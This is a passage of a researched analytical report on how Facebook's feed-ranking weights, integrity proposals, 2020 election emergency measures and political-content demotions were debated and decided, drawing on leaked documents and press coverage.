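Facebook was slower to act on findings about quality. Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many felt their feeds had gotten worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking favored divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race,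 while its self-care articles and animal posts did poorly.

Peretti had an obvious commercial interest, but Facebook's own analysis gave his complaint some support. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. This correlation didn't show that ranking was the cause, because a controversial story might attract both clicks and insults under any ranking system. The researcher's main concern was that publishers would notice the pattern and write accordingly.

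In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described complaints from political parties in Europe that the 2018 ranking change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

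This is evidence of what party staff believed, and politicians have an incentive to blame Facebook for a campaign style that voters dislike. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence at the time. Still, interviewing the people who wrote the posts was a sensible way to look for this harm. An A/B test could not easily have detected it, because a party's posts reach users in both groups.

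Other researchers traced much of the problem to reshares. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. According to Hagey and Horwitz, posts from close connections had become more trustworthy and meaningful under MSI, but the extra weight on reshares and comments more than offset that benefit.

The scoring system also interfered with the remedies that integrity teams already had. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, so halving the most extreme ones did not move those posts down the feed. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported for the Washington Post that Facebook weighted live video by up to 600 times because it wanted people to stream more of it. An internal document listed this weight as a partial cause of the "ultra-rapid virality"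 of several low-quality videos. An integrity team could therefore win approval for a demotion and still fail to move the posts it cared about most, because of boosts another team had set.

### Jeff Allen's troll-farm report

In October 2019 the data scientist Jeff Allen finished the last of four reports on troll farms, groups that run networks of pages under false pretenses for money or political influence. According to MIT Technology Review's account, excerpted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences operated from Kosovo and Macedonia. Together the pages reached 140 million US users a month. Sydney Business Insights relayed that troll farms ran all 15 of the top pages aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans and four of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans.

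Three-quarters of the people reached had never followed any of the pages, so Allen concluded that Facebook was choosing to give the pages their audience. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) quoted him as writing that the company had "not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates" to resist such operators. Facebook could delete 15,000 pages, but an operator could build new ones by again copying popular posts.

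Allen left that month. A former colleague who gave the report to MIT Technology Review said Allen was frustrated, in part because the company's leaders had "effectively ignored" his research. Allen declined to comment. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the magazine that the company had already been investigating these topics when Allen wrote his report, and had since set up teams, developed policies and taken aggressive action against such networks. Shortly before publishing its article in September 2021, the magazine found five of the troll-farm pages still active.

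### Angry reactions: adopted late

At least one employee questioned the reaction weights before MSI launched. Facebook planned to count each "love," "haha," "wow," "sad" and "angry" reaction, which it had introduced in 2016, five times as much as a like. The employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to an October 2021 news report carried by Canal Meio. He compared a post saying he had bought a coffee, which might get a few likes, with one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary," which would get angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible but that the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait.

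In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four times that of a like. By November 2019 researchers had found that "angry," "haha" and "wow" appeared more often on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news than on other political and health posts. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a dislike button, "You can use the angry face." But as a researcher pointed out that December, when users clicked the angry face to show dislike, the software showed them more of the same.

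In July 2019, staff circulated a proposal to cut the weights of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at a weight of four because they seemed safer. Merrill and Oremus reported that a plan to expand the measures worldwide was dropped at the last minute. Proposals to lower the weight of the anger reaction came up again later that year, and one employee suggested removing the button, but the weights stayed the same.

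In January 2020 the company cut all the reaction weights to 1.5, keeping them equal. When a researcher asked why they were still equal, a colleague answered that "the voice of caution won out" because the company did not want to judge the value of different emotions. The published accounts do not name the person who decided. Some employees had argued that anger was a "core human emotion" and that posts which made people angry could be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. This was a serious objection to treating anger as a sign of bad content, but a weaker reason to give an angry reaction more weight than a like, since an angry reaction with the same weight as a like would still have counted in favor of a protester's post.

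By mid-2020 researchers had also found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. That gave the company a reason, based on users' experience, to lower the reaction's weight without deciding whether anger was good for society. In a July planning document, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable," and they chose zero. Under Eat Your Veggies, communications staff could help stop a project, but here their advice contributed to a decision to make the larger cut.

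Facebook approved the change in September 2020, which raised the weight of "love" to 2. Merrill and Oremus put the new weight of "sad" at 2, but the report carried by Canal Meio lists it as 1. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook did not change, so there was no loss of engagement that might have justified keeping the old weight. The published accounts do not give the size of the improvement, and Facebook changed several weights at once, so the change to the anger weight may not account for all of it. Facebook adopted the proposal more than a year after staff first circulated it, and almost three years after the original warning.

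Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like,'" led readers to think that Facebook had singled out anger, when every emoji reaction had the same weight. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry," so love did far more to promote posts. Techdirt wrongly said that the 2018 cut to four points applied only to anger.

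The critics are right on the main point. In the vacation photo example, most of the political post's advantage came from comments, and the total reaction counts also support the critics. According to a 2020 document, people clicked like 63 billion times a week, love 11 billion times and angry 429 million times. At five points each, the angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from those three buttons.

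But a site-wide total can hide a large effect on particular posts. Angry reactions clustered on the posts that integrity staff were trying to suppress, so removing their points affected misinformation much more than it affected vacation photos. The rarity of angry reactions may explain why users' activity held steady. The headline overstated how much anger drove the feed, but the researchers who wanted its weight cut had found a way to reduce misinformation without reducing activity.

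The employees' arguments about the social value of anger may not reflect what executives were thinking. Many of the leaked posts came from people with no role in the decisions, as a former Facebook integrity employee warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. In October 2021, a Facebook spokeswoman confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero.

### Deep reshares: a limit for a few countries

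In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He wrote that harmful content could go viral before Facebook caught it, and that political operatives and publishers said they had relied more on negativity since the ranking change.

Research from that year strongly supported the proposal. A share of a share was four times as likely to expose people to misinformation as a typical photo or link, according to internal findings summarized by Social Media Today. After a few more shares, the risk was five to ten times as high, and in India people who encountered deep reshares were 20 times as likely to see misinformation. About 38 percent of views of misleading links and 65 percent of views of misleading photos came after two reshares.

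Those last two figures also indicate that most views of misleading links would have continued even if Facebook had stopped showing posts after the second reshare. Such a limit would also have blocked harmless jokes and appeals for lost dogs, but, like a change to a ranking weight, it would not have required anyone to judge individual posts. Another employee, a senior data scientist, went further and told News Feed executives to "kill the reshare button," according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in an open letter to Zuckerberg from the Center for Humane Technology.

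Later outside research supported the idea that long reshare chains matter. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) studied about a billion reshared posts from around the 2020 US election. Misinformation depended on a small number of active users who passed it along long chains, while other content spread mainly through pages and similar broadcasts. They thought this difference probably arose because Facebook concentrated its enforcement on pages, so the pattern may partly reflect the company's earlier choices.

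Facebook demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and staff found that this reduced inflammatory content. It did not adopt a general limit on deep reshares for the News Feed in this period, and the published accounts do not record who turned one down or why. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, restricted forwarding and reported a 70 percent drop in highly forwarded messages. But WhatsApp had no ranked feed, so the change did not put a feed team's targets at risk.

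### Downstream MSI and the April 2020 meeting

Integrity staff had more success with a narrower target, a part of the ranking score called "downstream MSI." It raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people would comment on the post or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A user could therefore see a post near the top of her feed because her friends, and their friends, were likely to comment on it or share it.

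Suppose a user's own predicted reactions give a birthday photo a score of 0.50 and a false health rumor a score of 0.30. Few people will share the photo, so downstream MSI adds only 0.05. The rumor is likely to set off a long argument, so it gets an extra 0.40. The rumor now ranks higher, with 0.70 to the photo's 0.55, even though this user cares more about the birthday. If Facebook stops applying the downstream term to health posts, the rumor drops to 0.30 and the photo ranks first.

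In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts decreased the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. The change only affected posts that the company recognized as civic or health content. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook announcement by staff who worked on societal violence, said that the civic classifier did not have high coverage in many of the countries most at risk. If the classifier missed the rumor in the example, the rumor would keep its 0.70 and stay on top. The staff planned a month-long test of removing one form of the term, the one for predicted shares, from all content in most of those countries. They thought general changes like this were easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

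The integrity team wanted to remove the boost more widely, and in April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took the idea to Zuckerberg. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she told colleagues in an account of the meeting that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. He was open to testing the approach, but she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted the proposal only for civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, and Zuckerberg declined to extend it to everything else.

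Zuckerberg's condition was hard for this proposal to meet because he was using MSI to judge a criticism of MSI. Downstream MSI existed to produce comments and shares, which earned most of the points in MSI. The original scale did not distinguish hostile comments from friendly ones, so a change that prevented 1,000 hostile comments could lower MSI by 30,000 points, and part of the intended benefit was counted as a loss. A small loss might not have been "material," however, and Zuckerberg may have reasonably feared that a wider change would suppress ordinary conversations too.

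Integrity staff could get around this problem by changing the metric. After September 2020, a ranking change that reduced angry reactions no longer lowered MSI, so any team could justify such a change more easily. According to Cameron and colleagues, another leaked file describes a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement-bait comments. Such revisions could help many later proposals, but they also affected how other teams' results looked. The September announcement included a reassurance that the company did not expect to restate its goals, though staff could discuss it "if the metric jumps are really big."

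Zuckerberg also heard a proposal that month, apparently in the same meeting, about the tactic Allen had studied. Some pages built large audiences by reposting material that had already gone viral, which staff called "manufactured virality." Time reported that these pages accounted for 64 percent of views of misinformation from pages but only 19 percent of all page views. Views of their posts were therefore about seven and a half times as likely to be views of misinformation as views of other pages' posts.

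The team proposed demoting such pages and told Zuckerberg that this would not reduce visits or likes, though some researchers thought it might reduce MSI. After hearing his feedback, staff wrote that they were "deprioritizing" the work in favor of projects with a "clearer integrity impact." They had admitted that they needed more research to establish the benefit, so his response was defensible on the evidence they gave him. But it also made that research less likely. He approved other ideas from the same presentation, including "personalized demotions" based on each user's feedback.

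Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that anyone had discouraged the research. He told Time that early results "didn't demonstrate a significant impact" and that researchers were free to continue. On MSI more broadly, he told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to employees from the fall of 2021, made the same argument and added that polarization had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but it does not address the narrower finding that parties and publishers had become more negative to suit the feed.

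Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, defended the process by saying that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that Facebook had an integrity team to find those problems and mitigate them as efficiently as possible. The team had found the problem with downstream MSI and tested a remedy, but it needed Zuckerberg's approval to apply it widely. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

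## 2020 to 2022: election emergency measures, the end of the civic team and the retreat from politics

In November 2020, Facebook's engineers and data scientists told colleagues about a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)." The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world," according to the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. The finding alarmed some employees because ranking strongly affects how many people a post reaches.

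The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to demote those posts. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely monitored these visits, which the company calls "sessions." "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," staff wrote in their summary, so they built a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but sessions and time spent held steady, and the company approved it.

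Sessions served as a guardrail metric in both the design of the measure and the decision to launch it. The team knew that a version that reduced sessions would have trouble getting approved, so it adjusted the strength of the demotion until sessions no longer fell. Nobody seems to have set a minimum number of bad posts the model had to suppress, so the safety benefit was whatever remained after that adjustment.

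A drop in sessions can be a fair warning that users are losing posts they value. The published accounts don't give the size of the drop, and it might have faded in a longer test. Joe Osborne, the Facebook spokesman, said that no News Feed change was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent," and that the employees who had talked to the Times had no authority to make decisions. Neither statement conflicts with the staff's summary of why they weakened the model.

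### Measures for an emergency

Facebook was willing to accept much larger trade-offs for a few weeks around the 2020 US election. Its civic integrity team prepared 63 "break-glass measures," temporary changes to ranking and other features to use if the vote led to unrest. NPR (2021) reported that they included slowing the growth of political groups, demoting posts and comments likely to incite violence, and designating the United States a "high risk location" so that the company could delete harmful posts more aggressively.

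The fullest account of these measures is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft memo by staff of the House committee that investigated the riot of January 6, 2021. The staff had internal documents, employee interviews and briefings from Meta. They were openly critical of the company, and the committee never adopted the draft as its own report.

One employee called "probable violating demotions" the most meaningful tool Facebook had found for reducing hate speech. If a classifier gave a post a 10 percent chance of breaking the rules, the software demoted it by 10 percent. Facebook normally removed posts automatically only when its classifier was right 95 percent of the time, and at that level it caught about 1 percent of hate speech. To catch 10 percent, Facebook would have had to let the classifier remove posts when it was right less than 25 percent of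 the time.

Out of 1,000 hateful posts, then, the strict setting catches about 10 and wrongly catches perhaps one innocent post. The loose setting catches 100 and wrongly catches at least 300. Deleting that many innocent posts would be hard to defend, but demoting them a little does much less damage. Facebook told the committee that it had accepted a high risk of such mistakes only for the election period.

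The civic team could design measures like this one but could not switch them on by itself. In April 2020 Zuckerberg had limited the strength of these demotions because he worried about their effect on meaningful social interactions. He later allowed them at full strength, but only as a break-glass measure. When staff asked that fall to use them more widely, John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, said he would be supportive but that it would mean "relitigating a prior decision." The public policy team also had final approval over the civic team's work, according to the House investigators.

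Zuckerberg made the decision on news quality too. Facebook gave each publisher a secret "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) score, based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score usually had little effect on ranking. Staff wanted to use it to demote weak publishers in October, but Zuckerberg delayed the change because he worried about changing which news sources people saw just before they voted. After the vote, a team showed him that false stories about the election were going viral, and he agreed to give the scores more weight. This made CNN, NPR and the New York Times more visible and hyperpartisan pages, such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left, less visible, Roose and colleagues reported.

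At a company meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, told reporters there had "never been a plan to make these permanent." Hegeman said Facebook would study and learn from the changes. By mid-December, Facebook had turned off the NEQ change.

Another group of staff wanted to find out which emergency tools worked best abroad. Their planned "big levers" experiment would compare three changes in at-risk countries, excluding the United States: removing the predicted-share part of downstream MSI, slowing posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares, and demoting posts from the second reshare onward. They planned to divide 3 percent of users among the three changes and keep another 1 percent as a control group. A colleague asked whether the evidence linking long reshare chains to misinformation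 came only from American data, and one of the staff pointed to results from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and to analysis for India and Indonesia. Although the staff had designed the changes for crises, they would judge them by MSI and sessions as well as by how much inflammatory content and misinformation they prevented.

Facebook used a limit based on a post's distance from its original author as a break-glass measure in the United States. Haugen said the company would not make the limit permanent because users would have had less to see. "Reshares are a crutch," she told a group of reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. Osborne gave another reason, that such limits treat all content equally and so affect harmless posts as well as misinformation.

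### "Correct the record" and hate bait

Two proposals from the same period were not tied to an emergency. One, "correct the record", would have notified users who had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend it to other subjects. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed the extension because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared false stories from right-wing websites.

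The other proposal was a classifier for "hate bait," meaning posts that don't break the hate speech rules but draw many hateful comments. Employees wanted to demote such posts in groups and on pages. Facebook adopted the classifier for groups only, after the policy team determined that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people with knowledge of the conversations.

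Rosen disputed both accounts. He said "correct the record" had been less effective than the company hoped, and that the company had chosen other ways to reduce misinformation. He argued that using the hate-bait classifier on pages could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, or let opponents hurt a page by filling it with toxic comments. He denied that political concerns or lost usage had decided either case.

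His objection about sabotage is a good one. Anyone can comment on a public page, but a group's administrators can often decide who joins, so there was a reason to treat the two differently. His claim about "correct the record" is harder to assess without the test results. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who later helped write the workshop paper on quality signals, wrote when he left in December 2020 that he had seen "a dozen proposals" to measure objective quality diluted or killed. He wrote that this was sometimes because they affected one side of American politics more than the other, and sometimes because nobody could present them as what users wanted. Another departing employee wrote in September 2020 that Facebook had rolled back Sparing Sharing, the limit on hyperactive users that Zuckerberg had approved in reduced form in 2017. These notes don't show what decided the two cases Rosen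 was asked about, but they make his blanket denial less convincing.

### How Facebook built and dissolved the civic team

The civic integrity team grew out of a product team that made election-day reminders and tools for voters. Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg agreed in 2018 to have it work on harmful political content as well but did not initially give it more staff, so a small group had to divide its time between the two. By 2020 it had about 300 people under Samidh Chakrabarti, who reported to Rosen.

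The team could investigate a problem, build a classifier and write a proposal on its own, but it needed agreement from others to launch almost anything and had to explain any likely effect on growth. Sometimes it got that agreement. In August 2020, staff warned Rosen that harmful civic groups were growing "faster than our integrity systems can handle." Facebook set up a task force and a tool for sending risky groups to human reviewers, which by December had led to the removal of 400 groups with more than a billion combined views.

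The same warning led Facebook to cap group invitations temporarily. Andy O'Connell, who ran product policy, recalled that 500 users had once sent 70,000 invitations to groups spreading vaccine misinformation, and that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting invitations. In October Facebook nevertheless limited each user to 100 a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250.

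Chakrabarti's relations with his colleagues were poor. When he called for the staff who wrote content rules to work separately from those who dealt with governments, Rosen told him that such talk "did not befit a leader at the company." Rosen wrote in Chakrabarti's performance review that he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams to meet expectations. Chakrabarti took this as a warning not to dissent. Rosen also acknowledged to Hegeman that the News Feed team had a "rocky relationship" with civic integrity.

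After the election, Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the flood of posts claiming fraud. By his account, in feedback he later sent to human resources, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action." Brian Fishman, who ran policy on dangerous organizations, did not remember Facebook doing such a study before January 6. If Chakrabarti's account is right, the team needed permission even to do research, which it had seemed able to do on its own.

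On December 2, 2020, Rosen announced that Facebook would divide the civic team's work among three groups. One would find long-term responses to fake accounts and other harms, another would build tools, and a third would monitor and respond to problems. Haugen, a former member of the team, told Congress the decision felt like "a betrayal of the promises" Facebook had made to people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. In her view, Facebook had weakened its integrity work when the country most needed it.

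Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's lessons through the rest of the company. The documents give this explanation some support. Facebook had been planning the reorganization for months, and Chakrabarti had commented on drafts during the summer and fall, so it was not simply a reaction to the team's behavior after the vote. Other integrity teams did not much like civic integrity either. A separate team that could not launch a change without the feed team also had a practical reason to want closer ties with the feed team.

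Haugen's reading is more persuasive on what the company lost. The team could never block a launch, but its leader's job was to raise civic harms with other executives, and Facebook did not give that job to anyone else. The later record also counts against the integration argument. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, an advocacy group's list of complaints, cites the Times' finding that about 60 people were working mainly on elections before the 2022 midterms, compared with more than 300 on the 2020 vote. Chakrabarti, who had left by then, noted that Meta's plans for the midterms included no temporary ranking changes. However, a midterm may need fewer people than a presidential election, and others at Meta were splitting their time between elections and other projects.

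### What Facebook switched off before January 6

By the beginning of December, Facebook's measures of violent and inciting content had fallen back to their levels from before the election, and the company set December 8 as the target for ending the emergency. The House investigators counted at least 34 of the 63 measures that Facebook rolled back after that date. An internal spreadsheet cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the number at up to 22, so the total depends on what one counts as a separate measure. The investigators listed dates for some of the most important ones:

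| Measure | On | Off | After the riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the classifier's confidence | October 20–29 | December 3 | Back on until January 25 |
| Slowing links to unfamiliar websites | October 9 | December 10 | No relaunch listed |
| Demoting users who repeatedly posted misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | Back on January 14–29 |
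| More weight for NEQ scores | November 7 | December 10 | Back on January 13 to February 16 |
| Limit of 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | December 16 | Back on, then reserved for emergencies |
| No recommendations of civic groups | October 20 | Stayed on | Permanent |

During the rollback, Facebook staff mistakenly turned off three measures for groups too early, including one that froze comments where hate speech was common. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious." Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections through the Georgia runoff elections on January 5. Facebook's leaders decided that break-glass measures were for national events that might overwhelm normal enforcement, and that a state election did not qualify.

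Meanwhile, people who believed that fraud had cost President Trump the election were organizing in Facebook groups under the name "Stop the Steal." The first group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it over calls for violence. By the end of November there were 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. It had no rule against false claims that an election was stolen, so moderators had to wait for a group to accumulate other violations. Fishman argued for moving faster, but he told the committee that a ban on such claims would have silenced much of the political right.

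On January 6, users reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the hourly rate of the week before, according to an internal document that Good Morning America described. Facebook began turning the measures back on that day. Haugen told "60 Minutes" that it had turned them off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety." Rosen (2021) replied in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had ended some measures gradually as the warning signs receded and kept many others through the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook had handled one measure on a long list, and said that those who broke the law and those who incited them were responsible.

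The dates partly support Rosen. Most of the 321 groups appeared in November, when nearly all the measures were still on, and Facebook never resumed recommending civic groups. The rollback therefore cannot explain how the movement started on the platform. It could still have affected how far false claims spread in the last weeks before the riot, but nobody can say by how much. The earlier decision not to study the problem seems the hardest to defend, because studying it would not have reduced engagement.

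An internal review reached a similar conclusion about what Facebook had overlooked. It found that 0.3 percent of members of the Stop the Steal groups had sent 30 percent of the invitations, and that these members were closely connected. According to the review, "Early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network" (Fortune, 2021). In 2021 Facebook wrote a policy against networks of accounts that coordinate to break its rules.

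In February 2021 the Growth team "urgently" asked Facebook to end all the emergency measures for groups, including the limit on invitations. An assessment that month found that the limit had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 percent and the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. It also found that the limit had slowed 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on November 4 and 250 the next day. A test that averages over millions of ordinary groups will easily detect lost invitations, but it will probably miss a benefit that comes from a few dangerous groups. Facebook decided to keep the limit only for emergencies, so staff would again have to recognize the danger in time.

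Facebook kept some of the changes, including the rule on civic groups and a version of its demotion for likely hate speech. After the riot it also capped the boost for live video at 60 times, a tenth of the earlier maximum, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

### Less politics in the feed

On an earnings call three weeks after the riot, Zuckerberg said users did not want "politics and fighting to take over" their experience. In February 2021 Facebook began showing less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the tests in *Political Content in Feeds*. The year before, Anna Stepanov had taken Zuckerberg the proposal to remove downstream MSI more widely. In August she and Gupta wrote that Facebook would put "less emphasis" on predicted comments and shares for political posts,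 and more weight on whether users were likely to give negative feedback.

The announcement understated the change. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of civic and health posts altogether. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is ...* quotes an internal document in which staff wrote "We take away all weight" for these predictions. In the invented value model example used earlier, predicted comments contributed 0.60 of post B's score of 0.65. If B were a political post, it would now score 0.05 and rank far below the harmless post A.

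This was a stronger version of what some researchers had wanted for years. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the loss. It also considered the change "defensible" because it did not require censoring viewpoints or trusting an imprecise classifier to identify bad posts. Software still had to identify political posts, but an error would not amount to accusing anyone of lying.

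In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to the part of the Journal's report reproduced by Election Law Blog. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.

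The company's researchers explained the poor results in a presentation, warning that most users wanted the same amount of civic content or more but were bothered by divisiveness and misinformation. Suppressing the whole subject therefore removed many posts that people valued. It also did not improve Facebook's reputation, since about 60 percent of American users continued to say that the platform had a negative effect on politics.

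The Washington Times (2023) reported that an internal analysis found heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost." By the summer of 2022, Meta had dropped the harshest approach, and in July it applied the reduced emphasis on comments and shares worldwide. Spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company had tested various approaches and settled on changes that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want." Politics fell from 6 percent of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3 percent, according to documents cited by Social Media Today.

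Even the softer policy seems to have affected mainstream politicians as well as extremists. *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, a study of more than 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and extremist accounts, found that average views per post for reelected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to a low of about 15,000. The decline began about ten months before Meta announced the policy worldwide. This timing fits the company's gradual expansion of its tests, but a study of published posts cannot separate the effect of the comment and share weights from the effect of the heavier demotions.

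In January 2025 Meta began recommending more political content again. Zuckerberg explained that "the community asked to see less politics" for a while but that "it feels like we're in a new era now," as Donnelly reported in *Meta's Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs*. Publishers got little of the extra traffic they had hoped for. Meta's public log of the policy does not show whether the company restored the weights on comments and shares, so it is unclear what happened to the researchers' original proposal.

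### Why Facebook changed its mind in 2021

Researchers supplied the idea and most of the evidence. They had persuaded Facebook to remove downstream MSI from civic and health posts months before the riot. Without this work, executives looking for a quick way to calm the feed in 2021 might well have gone straight to the blunt demotion that later failed.

The riot probably influenced the timing more than the researchers' case did. In April 2020 Zuckerberg did not want to accept a material loss of MSI to extend the change. Less than a year later he was publicly promising less politics, and the company later accepted a loss of usage. Users' complaints about political fighting, which predated the riot, were also a reason. But the researchers' case had not strengthened enough in those months to explain the reversal by itself.

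Haugen's disclosures came too late to have caused the first change. Facebook announced the cut in comment and share weights on August 31, 2021, and the Journal published its first articles based on her documents in September. The disclosures may have contributed to the harsher decision late that year, since they added to the criticism that Zuckerberg and the board were tired of, although the Journal's sources did not single them out. Facebook cited the August change in response to the Journal's reporting on the 2018 ranking formula, pointing to its "new tests to reduce political content," according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

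## Whether quality ranking cost growth: long-run tests at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because people in a test opened the app less often, and Zuckerberg would not extend the downstream MSI change if it reduced MSI much. Such decisions make business sense if the losses seen in a short experiment last. Facebook could check this for some of its quality rules because it kept a random group of users, the "minimal integrity holdout," on a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts.

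After a month these users were more active than other people by most measures, and they saw about 0.4 percent more posts. The biggest differences came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms," websites that exist mainly to show ads. But after two years, the holdout users were less active overall than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month result from a leaked 2019 document and the two-year result from Horwitz's *Broken Code*. They don't say how large the later decline was.

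YouTube saw a similar reversal. In 2015 its staff noticed tabloid-style videos on users' homepages and began to demote them. Three weeks into the test, watch time was down 0.5 percent. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group, according to Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering leader quoted in investor John Doerr's book on corporate goals. In a later public explanation of its recommendations, YouTube reported a 0.5 percent gain over two and a half months and left out the early dip.

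YouTube had accepted a much larger short-term loss in 2012, when it added watch time to a system that had relied on clicks. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but Goodrow reported that more users kept coming back in the long run.

### What a two-week test misses

People click on a misleading headline at once, but it may take months of disappointment before they open the app less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

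Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately costs a company 0.5 percent of users' activity, and that people gradually come back more often because the feed is better, which eventually adds 1 percent. If half of that gain arrives every 30 days, the net percentage change after t days is:

−0.5 + 1.0 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

On these invented numbers, activity is down about 0.2 percent after 14 days, unchanged after 30 and up almost 0.4 percent after 90. A team that tests for two weeks will see a loss and may drop a change that would have increased activity by day 90.

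Sigerson and colleagues note that teams also tend to stop a test early if the first results are very bad, so companies have less long-run data on changes that start badly. Teams may therefore never learn that a quality rule would have recovered from a large early loss.

Longer tests have drawbacks too. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and an integrity holdout shows some users worse posts for years. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a related practice, in which the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, companies usually left long holdouts running and eventually ended them "without any learning."

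### How far the reversals generalize

For most product changes, a manager can trust the direction of a short test. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of them. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant gain later became a significant loss, or the reverse. The workshop participants also thought that reversals get disproportionate attention in published work because they are interesting.

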